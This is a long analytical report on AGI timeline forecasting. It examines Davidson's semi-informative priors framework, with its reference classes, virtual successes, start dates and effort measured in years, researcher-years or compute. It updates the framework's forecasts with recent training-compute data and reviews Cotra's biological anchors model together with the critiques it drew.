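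Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality and teleportation. They also suggested looking at the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with computers (from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing) and flight (from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). Davidson did not work out what these classes would imply. Computers took about a century, and treating that as the median wait would suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/100. Flight took more than 2,000 years, which would suggest a first-trial probability below 1/2,000 and a chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 below 0.5%. Both examples come from the same class, so agreeing on a reference class can still leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

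### Why the other two inputs matter less

The number of virtual successes expresses how confident a forecaster is in her first estimate. She should use a high number if AGI closely resembles a single group of projects that all took about equally long, and a low number if it resembles several groups that differ from one another.

Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which reactions to failure seem sensible. Suppose someone gives AGI a 1/100 chance in the first year and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which he finds too drastic because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising at 1/100 a year. With ten, it falls only to 1/110 even after 100 years of failure. He finds that too small a change, since 100 failures in a row had only about a 37% chance.

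He prefers to use between a half and one virtual success, and the choice within that range hardly affects the result. When N is 300, reducing the number from one to a half lowers the forecast for 2027–2036 from 2.6% to 2.2%. The same change roughly halves the forecast under Laplace's rule, where nearly all the doubt about AGI comes from the failures.

The start date matters less for the same reason. Counting from 2012 instead of 1956 more than triples Laplace's forecast for 2027–2036, but with N at 300 it raises the forecast only from 2.6% to 3.1%. The later start removes 56 failures, which is most of the total of 81 in Laplace's calculation but only about 15% of the total of 379 when N is 300.

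A very early start date lowers the forecast sharply only if ancient years count as much as modern ones. Someone could argue that the count should begin in 5000 BC because people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then is a full trial, the chance for 2027–2036 drops to 0.1%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for less. Davidson tried weighting the years by world population, by economic growth and by growth in French income per person, which he used as a measure of technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast for 2027–2036 falls only to between 1.7% and 1.9%.

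This also shows that start dates and first-trial probabilities are partly interchangeable. Under the weighting by French incomes, someone who starts in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 has the same beliefs by 1956 as someone who starts in 1956 with 1/239, because the later forecaster's prior already includes the earlier failures.

However, all these comparisons hold the first-trial probability fixed when the start date changes, which may be unreasonable. A forecaster who starts in 2012 because she thinks deep learning brought AGI within reach also has a reason to be more optimistic about the first year. If she uses 1/50, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 is 14%, more than five times the central figure. Davidson found that his highest estimates came from combining a late start date with a high first-trial probability. The start date is therefore a minor input only for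 people who would use a first-trial probability of about 1/300 regardless of start date.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's framework, explains that the framework treats the development of AGI as a sequence of trials. A commenter on its LessWrong version thought this was reasonable as an abstract model, but argued that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability or to connect it with the success of all later ones. The commenter called the resulting prior "useless" and not even semi-informative.

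The objection has some force, because the formula makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI, when nobody could have built it with the computers of the time. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic. In an appendix written before the comment, he argues that the framework doesn't need trials, because it can be treated as a probability distribution over the total number of years AGI might take. With N at 300, AGI has a 14% chance of taking 50 years or less, a 25% chance of taking 100 or less, and a 20% chance of taking more than 1,200. Someone who finds the idea of a first trial meaningless can still judge whether 25% within a century is too high or too low, and that judgement is enough to set N.

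He also argues that other ways of spreading the probability would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, as long as the chance for the first century stays the same. To check this, he modelled AGI as a set of independent achievements, all of which researchers must complete. The chance of AGI then starts near zero, rises for decades and slowly declines, which is much more plausible. His forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moves from the early years to later ones, some of which are still ahead.

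This check assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain. Suppose she had known in 2020 that three independent ones were still missing. Even Laplace's rule would have given each only a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, which makes the chance of completing all three 0.8%. Someone in isolation cannot know what is missing, but AI researchers have opinions about it, and those opinions could change the forecast by much more than a factor of two.

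Davidson's reply therefore deals with the complaint about trials, but the forecast still depends on the 25%. That number comes from the list of scientific successes and the division by three, and changing the curve doesn't make it any better supported.

### What the academic reviewers thought

Three academic reviews accompany the report. The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers must dig for them before they can update their beliefs. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected to the precision of Davidson's overall estimate, then 7.3%, because they thought the decimal place hid how vague the reasoning behind it was.

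Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, considered the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, although he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He mainly objected to summarising the uncertainty in one probability. We would give heads a probability of 1/2 for both a coin we know is fair and a coin we know nothing about, but we might want to bet on them differently. He would keep a set of priors, give each a weight, and choose the action that minimises weighted regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

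Davidson answered with an example in which keeping the priors separate, instead of averaging them, changes the decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted priors, four imply that AGI is far away and one that it is near. Investing then has an expected value of 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. But investing can turn out at most 1 worse than the alternative, while not investing can turn out 2 worse, so someone who minimises the greatest possible regret invests. Such a person would find the separate figures of 0.9%, 2.6% and 5.6% for 2027–2036 more useful than their average.

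Halpern also suspected that the report had missed relevant factors. For example, a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Either event would change the chance of success from one year to the next. Davidson agreed that the report probably leaves out such "unknown unknowns" and described it as one perspective on the question.

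### Mathematical conjectures now that AI can solve them

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The 1/170 rate for conjectures came from human effort, so it probably no longer describes how quickly conjectures are solved. Measuring the new rate would require taking a list of conjectures from before 2026 and counting how many have been solved since. At the old rate, fewer than one in a hundred should be solved in a year. A list of AI's successes would not be enough, because it would have the same bias as the list of scientific triumphs.

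A higher rate would not justify a higher first-trial probability for AGI. That probability is meant to reflect how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it, and the new rate is high only because AI has become so capable. Using the new rate in the prior would include evidence that Davidson meant to exclude, and a forecaster who later updated on AI's abilities would count that evidence twice. The proofs should instead be used to update the prior. They also support Davidson's doubts about the comparison, since AI has solved famous conjectures while people still disagree about whether AGI exists.

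They matter more for the assumption that one year of research is much like another. If AI now speeds up AI research as well as mathematics, one calendar year may count as several trials. Suppose, for illustration, that each year from 2027 counts as ten. With N at 300, the ten years to the end of 2036 then contain 100 trials, and the chance of AGI rises from 2.6% to 100/469, or 21%. The speed-up in mathematics may not fully carry over to AI research, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing an idea in AI research can require a long and expensive training run.

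## Counting attempts in years, researchers or computing power

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort when the effort is growing. Suppose a field has tried and failed to reach its goal for 64 years. If the field stays the same size throughout, the next 16 years add a quarter to the work already done. If its cumulative total of work grows by 11% a year instead, the next 16 years add more than four times the work done so far.

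How much this raises the chance of success depends on how much each additional unit of work contributes. Davidson also ran his calculation with researchers' time and with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. His central forecast for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' time and 15% with training compute.

### Researchers' time

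Here a trial is a 1% rise in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. The choice comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially, while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate. If φ were 1, that rate would have risen with the number of researchers, so Jones argued that φ must be below 1.

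Let R be the cumulative number of researcher-years, so that L is the rate at which R grows. In the model's solution, A is proportional to R raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 1/2, for example, A grows with the square of R, and a 1% rise in R raises A by about 2% however large R already is. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which means that the chance from a 1% rise in R is also the same however large R is.

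He derived the new first-trial probability from the old one of 1/300, reasoning that a field growing at an ordinary rate should get the same forecast in either unit. He took the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. A year at that rate contains 4.2 trials, so a median wait of 299 years becomes about 1,265 trials.

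For AI he assumed growth of 11% a year, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown that fast for two decades. At that rate, a year contains 10.5 trials, so each year of AI research counts as 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure count as 159, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 count as 40. The formula from the previous section gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

Growth increases the number of past failures as much as the number of future attempts, which limits how far it can raise the forecast. Even extremely fast growth could not push the forecast above 16/80, or 20%, if the growth rate stayed constant. Growth raises the forecast by reducing the weight of the 299 virtual failures, which represent how hard AGI looked in 1956.

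Both growth rates are uncertain. The sources Davidson consulted implied rates from 3% to 21% a year for AI research, which give forecasts from 3.2% to 11%. Raising the normal rate to 8.6%, the high end for individual research fields, lowers the central forecast to 5.1%. He also assumed that AI research grows at a constant rate from 1956 to 2036. If growth has sped up, a larger share of the trials is still to come, and the forecast should be higher.

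If 2026 ends without AGI and the 11% growth continues, the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 will be 5.0%, about twice the 2.6% that yearly trials give.

### Computing power

In the compute version, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a single system. A tenfold rise contains about 231 trials, since 1.01^231 ≈ 10.

To get a first-trial probability, Davidson needed an exchange rate between research and compute. He used an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when the total of researcher-years roughly doubled. So he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. A compute trial then has a fifth of the chance of a researcher-year trial, or about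 1/6,300 for the first one. (Working backwards from his rounded results gives 1/5,700 to 1/6,200. The difference changes the forecasts below by less than a percentage point.)

The count of failed trials starts from the amount of computing that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest training run at the time, had cost about $4.6 million. Lower prices and higher spending together increased the computing used by 17.7 orders of magnitude, which counts as roughly 4,090 failed trials.

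For the years to 2036 he assumed that the price would fall by another factor of 100, and he considered two levels of spending. If the largest run costs $100 million in 2036, compute grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, compute grows by 6.3 and the chance is 13%. (The heading of his second table repeats the $100 million figure, but its numbers belong to the $100 billion case.)

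These two cases average about 10%. His central estimate of 15% is higher because he also averaged in forecasts based on the computing done by brains and by evolution, and in some of those the count of failures starts much later.

The start date matters more here than it did with yearly trials, because a later start removes real failures, and these make up a larger share of all failures, real and virtual. By 2020 that share was 18% when counted in years, 35% in researcher-years and 39% in compute. Starting in 2000 raises the researcher-year forecast from 8% to 10%, and its high-end version from 15% to 25%. The number of virtual successes also matters more, for the same reason. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the researcher-year forecast from 8% to 5.8%.

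### How much of the expected growth has already happened

GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to a list of training runs from Epoch AI. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 1,600 times as much, or 3.2 orders of magnitude. The low-spending case allowed for growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude from 2020 to 2036, so about 96% of that growth took place in the first five years. Half of the growth in the high-spending case has also happened.

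Both cases underestimated how fast training compute would grow. They imply that the largest run grows by a factor of 1.6 or 2.5 a year, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The low-spending case allowed $100 million for the largest run in 2036, a figure Davidson called conservative. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent about a hundred times as much, nearly $10 billion, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that covers much more than one training run.

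The forecasts in the next table are new calculations for this report, using Davidson's formula with Grok 4's compute. They keep 1/6,300 as the first-trial probability and 1956 as the start date, and assume that 2026 ends without AGI.

| Largest training run up to 2036 | Orders of magnitude still to come | Trials still to come | Chance of AGI, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $100 million in 2036 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.3% |
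| Costs $1 billion in 2036 | 1.1 | 261 | 2.3% |
| Costs $100 billion in 2036 | 3.1 | 724 | 6.1% |
| Grows 5× a year to 2030, then only as chips get cheaper | 3.8 | 888 | 7.4% |
| Grows 5× a year to 2036 | 7.0 | 1,618 | 12.7% |

The 0.3% figure rests on a forecast that the largest training run in 2036 will be barely bigger than the largest in 2025. Almost nobody would now make that forecast, so the figure is no reason to think AGI is far off.

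The 12.7% is hard to believe for the opposite reason. Epoch AI reports that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion in ten years. Epoch AI expects present trends to last until 2030, but growth in computing power could slow sooner. In a separate analysis, it estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018 and will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. The row that slows after 2030 is based on spending levelling off then, while chips keep improving at their recent rate of 49% a year per dollar.

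That leaves about 6% or 7%, and uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute changes this only a little. Epoch AI considers even its most confident compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. An error of that size would move the $100 billion case from 6.1% to between 5.2% and 7.0%. Companies may also have trained larger models without revealing their size. If the largest training run is already ten times bigger than Grok 4's, the probability in the same case falls to about 4%.

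A larger run would lower the forecast because this framework counts past growth that did not produce AGI as a further series of failures. Only future growth can raise the chance of success. The formula gave about a 7% chance that the increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would produce AGI.

### Whether the largest run is the right thing to count

The compute version only makes sense if AI advances through larger training runs. That was a reasonable simplification in 2020, but it fits the years since less well. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so the compute version doesn't count it as a trial. Yet GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scores 147.4.

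One reason is that companies found they could improve an existing model by training it to reason, at a small fraction of the cost of a larger initial run, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. There has been no known trial under the strict definition since July 2025, although AI has improved a great deal in that time.

Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but chose the largest training run because it was easier to measure and forecast. His preferred measure would handle GPT-5 better. Developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Davidson also suggested defining a trial by a combination of researchers' work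 and compute, but left this for future research.

### Whether every percentage rise is equally promising

Estimates in both new units depend on the assumption that each 1% increase in effort has the same chance of success. This assumption suits someone who has no idea whether AGI needs ten times more effort or a million times more, because it treats every tenfold increase alike. It is the equal-ratios prior from the cube factory example, applied to effort instead of length.

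Taken literally, though, it gives the increase from one dollar's worth of computing to ten in 1956 the same weight as the last tenfold increase before Grok 4. Most of the failed trials come from increases like the 1956 one, although nobody could have built AGI with ten dollars of computing then. If the count starts instead with AlexNet, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, the number of failed trials up to Grok 4 drops from about 4,830 to 2,090. The forecast for the $100 billion case rises from 6.1% to 7.9%, and it would rise further for anyone who also thought AGI became easier to build once deep learning worked.

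The capabilities index provides a partial test of whether each percentage rise in compute brings similar progress. If it does, steady exponential growth in compute should produce steady gains. Consistent with this, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If compute grows fivefold a year, those rates equal about 20 and 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. A percentage rise in compute therefore seems to bring more progress with some methods than with others. The test is also weak because nobody knows how many points on the index correspond to AGI.

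The main alternative is to give every researcher-year the same chance of producing AGI, however many came before it. Davidson rejected this because it concentrates the probability in a short period, making AGI much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. The forecast also becomes extremely sensitive to the growth in research that the forecaster assumed when setting her initial probability. Suppose she gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first century of research. If she assumed ordinary growth of 4.3% a year, AI research growing at 11% does that century's work in about 40 years, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 78%. If she assumed 11% growth, most of the century's work falls in its final decades, and the chance is 3%.

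Counting percentage rises gives more stable answers, but it assumes sharply diminishing returns. The effect is clear if the number of AI researchers stops growing in 2100, because each new 1% rise in total research effort to date then takes longer than the last. Davidson calculated that even with growth of about 13% a year until then, there would be a 28% chance of AGI taking more than a million years.

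The formula also works badly with an upper limit. His example is someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is a trial, the formula puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, although nothing she believes favours the low end. This happens because the distribution has such a long tail that leaving only 10% above 10⁴⁰ means crowding the rest near the bottom. He recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in such cases.

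### The combined forecast

For his final estimates, Davidson gave each of the three units a weight and set aside some probability for AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each view had predicted the lack of AGI up to 2020.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | Always 1956 | Mostly 1956 (2000 gets 15%) | Mostly 2000 (1956 gets 20%) |
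| Starting weight for calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight for researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight for compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting probability that AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest run in 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
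| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 should have shifted those weights to 39% and 61% by 2020. This is because 64 years without AGI are more likely if the first-trial probability is lower. The shift reduces their probability of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%.

Failures also raise the probability that AGI is impossible. If that probability starts at 20%, 64 years of failure raise it to only 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% with 1/10. Davidson finds such a large increase implausible after only 64 years, and treats this as a further reason to keep the first-trial probability low.

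He set the weights by intuition, and they affect the estimates. The high estimate is more than ten times the low one, partly because each column combines several inputs that all move the estimate in the same direction. He considers both ends quite extreme for that reason. Compute has no weight in the low column and 40% in the high one, so a reader who doubts that larger training runs lead to AGI has a reason to prefer the lower figures.

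The updated forecasts for 2027–2036 give AGI a probability of 2.6% when attempts are counted in calendar years, 5.0% in researcher-years, and 7.4% in compute if its growth slows after 2030. Their equally weighted average is 5%, similar to his central estimate. This average doesn't account for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

### Progress that the calculation leaves out

As in the yearly version, Davidson left out what AI systems can do, what AI researchers think and any estimate of how far the field has come. In 2022 *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* listed this among the framework's weaknesses, saying it made the near-term forecasts too high. The formula gave AGI some chance of arriving within a year or two, even though the systems of the time were obviously not close to it.

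Davidson suggested that readers who believed in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count those years as failures in advance. This lowered his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The same adjustment now applies for anyone who thinks AGI did not exist at the end of 2025.

Today the missing evidence mostly points the other way. The person in isolation since 1956 would have become steadily less hopeful while AI systems learned to write software and prove famous conjectures. She would be reasoning correctly from what she knew, but today's forecasters have evidence that she lacks.

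Davidson answers that the result is a starting point, to which people should add whatever else they know. To get from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI was certain to have its present abilities if AGI is coming by 2036, and had a one in ten chance of having them otherwise. Their forecast would rise to about a third. Someone who thought those abilities were equally likely either way would stay at 4.6%. The two forecasts would differ by a factor of seven, even if both people agreed about the prior and about what AI can do.

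Davidson says it would be pointless to construct a prior for the next iPhone's release date if Apple had already announced it. He also considers the method less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. People can measure how fast training compute is growing, but a forecaster would still need to estimate how much of it AGI requires.

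## Biological anchors: computing power compared with brains and evolution

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody knows how much compute it would take. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount by comparing AI with human brains and with the evolution that produced them. She defined a transformative model as one that could raise the world economy's growth rate from about 3% a year to about 30%. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that many. Her median date was about 2052.

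She answered the first question in six ways, each starting from a quantity in nature, called a biological anchor. The anchors range from the computation one human brain performs before adulthood to the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons, which is 10¹⁷ times as much.

### From a brain to a training run

The human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra's central estimate for this activity was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run at human speed, since its design might be less efficient than the brain's. If it resembled the large neural networks of 2020, it would then have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

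Larger models need more examples to learn from. Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per second at human speed, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples it needs. She set K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, based mainly on experience with existing models. These values give about 650 trillion examples, or about two per parameter.

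H is the effective horizon, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. The effect of a change shows within about a second if the model is predicting the next word, but might take years to show if it is learning to run a company. (The effective horizon is different from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete once trained.) With an effective horizon of nine hours, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used ranges of values instead of single ones and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

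The effective horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and the compute requirement rises in proportion to the horizon.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals need a few years. A system that could take over scientific research would have to learn new skills about as fast as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to discover it, as evolution did. Evolution tested changes over whole generations, so a training run might also need months or years per example.

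People can also shorten the horizon by rewarding behaviour now for benefits that come much later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. A long decision may consist of short steps of reasoning that a model can learn separately, and some long-term skills may need only a few examples.

To show how much depends on the mixture, Cotra imagined a model that spends a fixed share of its training on one-second skills, the same share of what remains on ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%, which makes training take about 150,000 times as much compute.

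### The six anchors and their weights

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | One brain running for 32 years (10²⁴ FLOP), then adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 5 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
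| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 had already taken about a third of that. Cotra thought the requirement was much higher, partly because GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and was still far less useful than a person. She therefore multiplied the 10²⁴ figure by 1,000.

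She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, and gave less probability to amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built the model already. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among genomes rather than specifying the brain synapse by synapse, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network that compact. She also noted that mice have genomes of nearly the same size. If genome size determined the cost, a mouse-sized model that learned new games as fast as a person would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, but nobody had made one.

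For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds, roughly the time since the first neurons, by 10²⁵ FLOP a second. She got that rate by assuming 10²¹ creatures alive at any moment, each performing about 10,000 FLOP a second. Tiny worms called nematodes account for most of the total.

Each of these is a reference class with one member. Billions of people have grown up, but all with versions of the same evolved brain, and evolution is known to have produced human-level intelligence only once. A single case gives no base rate, and although it shows that a certain amount of compute was enough, it doesn't show how much less would have been enough or how lucky evolution was. The weights therefore had to come from judgement, and Cotra acknowledged that they depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

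She did have some evidence against the highest anchor. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. If AI had to match the computation used by evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

### From compute to a date

Effective compute is the training compute a developer can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It grows when chips get cheaper, developers spend more or algorithms improve, and Cotra projected all three. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required about every three years, but that the total reduction by 2100 would be at most 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon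 anchors and 1,000-fold for the genome anchor.

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* (2022). *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's own overall median was 2050, slightly earlier than the model's, and that the model's estimate of the chance that enough compute would be available by then was about 46%.

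She also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability for 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive version. The best guess is more than twice Davidson's central estimate of 8% for the same year.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called the report's numbers "very much in flux". She said she had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and much less on prices, spending and algorithms. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that her distribution for the requirement covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it should do little to narrow uncertainty about the date of transformative AI.

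A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist argued that the whole model came down to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue to make computing cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of computing, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, answers that the model is still useful because it calculates when developers will be able to afford each amount. That is right, but the calculation can only be as good as the growth rates it uses, and nostalgebraist had also noticed that Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research.

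### Whether brains are a fair comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method altogether in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to predict the amount the other needs. In Alexander's retelling, scientists in a laboratory and nematodes eating one another are such different ways of designing things that "it's crazy to use one as an estimate for the other".

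Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. If the methods of 2020 would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones and would probably find one first. He therefore expected AGI before the model's date, either because existing methods would produce it sooner than Cotra thought or because better methods would replace them.

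Karnofsky replied that he used the anchors to inform and bound a forecast, and didn't expect them to identify the date. He had already conceded much of the point about better methods in his summary of the method. He found it hard to rule out that ingenuity would lead to transformative AI with far less computation than brute-force training, and he thought Cotra's numbers were more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive. He also said they could be too aggressive, because computing power may not be the main obstacle and it may be very hard to set up a training process in which a model can attempt scientific research millions of times.

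The reply defends the method but gives up the 50% probability of transformative AI by 2052 as a best estimate. If the anchors show how much compute would surely be enough, that figure is a minimum, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date.

Even the highest anchor may not be a safe upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra counted the computation inside animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review this and other criticisms, the most extreme of which would raise the figure to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. They use thermodynamics to estimate an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's number.

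Cotra based the allowance for AI's inefficiency partly on how other technologies compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, criticized this because most of the comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have led to much the same allowance twenty years earlier or later.

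This matters because Cotra used the allowance to estimate how much computation training would require with 2020 algorithms, and then assumed that better algorithms would reduce that amount over time. Suppose someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. Their estimate of the computation required in 2020 would have been almost 200 times lower than Cotra's, even though it was based on the same biological evidence.

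Schneider-Joseph gives Cotra's allowance as 2.5 orders of magnitude, but the central value in Cotra's final calculation was one order of magnitude. A model that takes ten times as much computation to run also has about ten times as many parameters and needs more training examples, so each order of magnitude in the model's size adds about two to the training compute. Using 2.5 would therefore have raised the requirement by about three orders of magnitude.

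One of Cotra's side calculations can now be compared with events. She asked why no model in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and estimated that training a model to do so would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. (Her printed formula contains the wrong parameter count, but the result follows from the 3 billion parameters she mentions just before it.) Grok 4 used about 25 times that much compute in 2025, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved most of the unfamiliar interactive puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. This fits her estimate loosely, because she had imagined a model trained specifically to learn new games, with hour-long examples, and the puzzles are not full video games.

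### How the projected growth compares with the record

Alexander's 2026 article compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson expected with those Epoch AI later measured. It draws on work by John Croxton, who had updated a later model of Davidson's with the new data.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Gain from algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
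| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. That 3.6 appears twice is a coincidence.

On a logarithmic scale, the estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error. Cotra relied mainly on the ImageNet analysis that Davidson also used, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative tasks because nobody could yet measure progress on them, whereas researchers can work directly on a benchmark like ImageNet. As Alexander explains, later research found that the measured speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and algorithms were improving much faster on tasks at the frontier.

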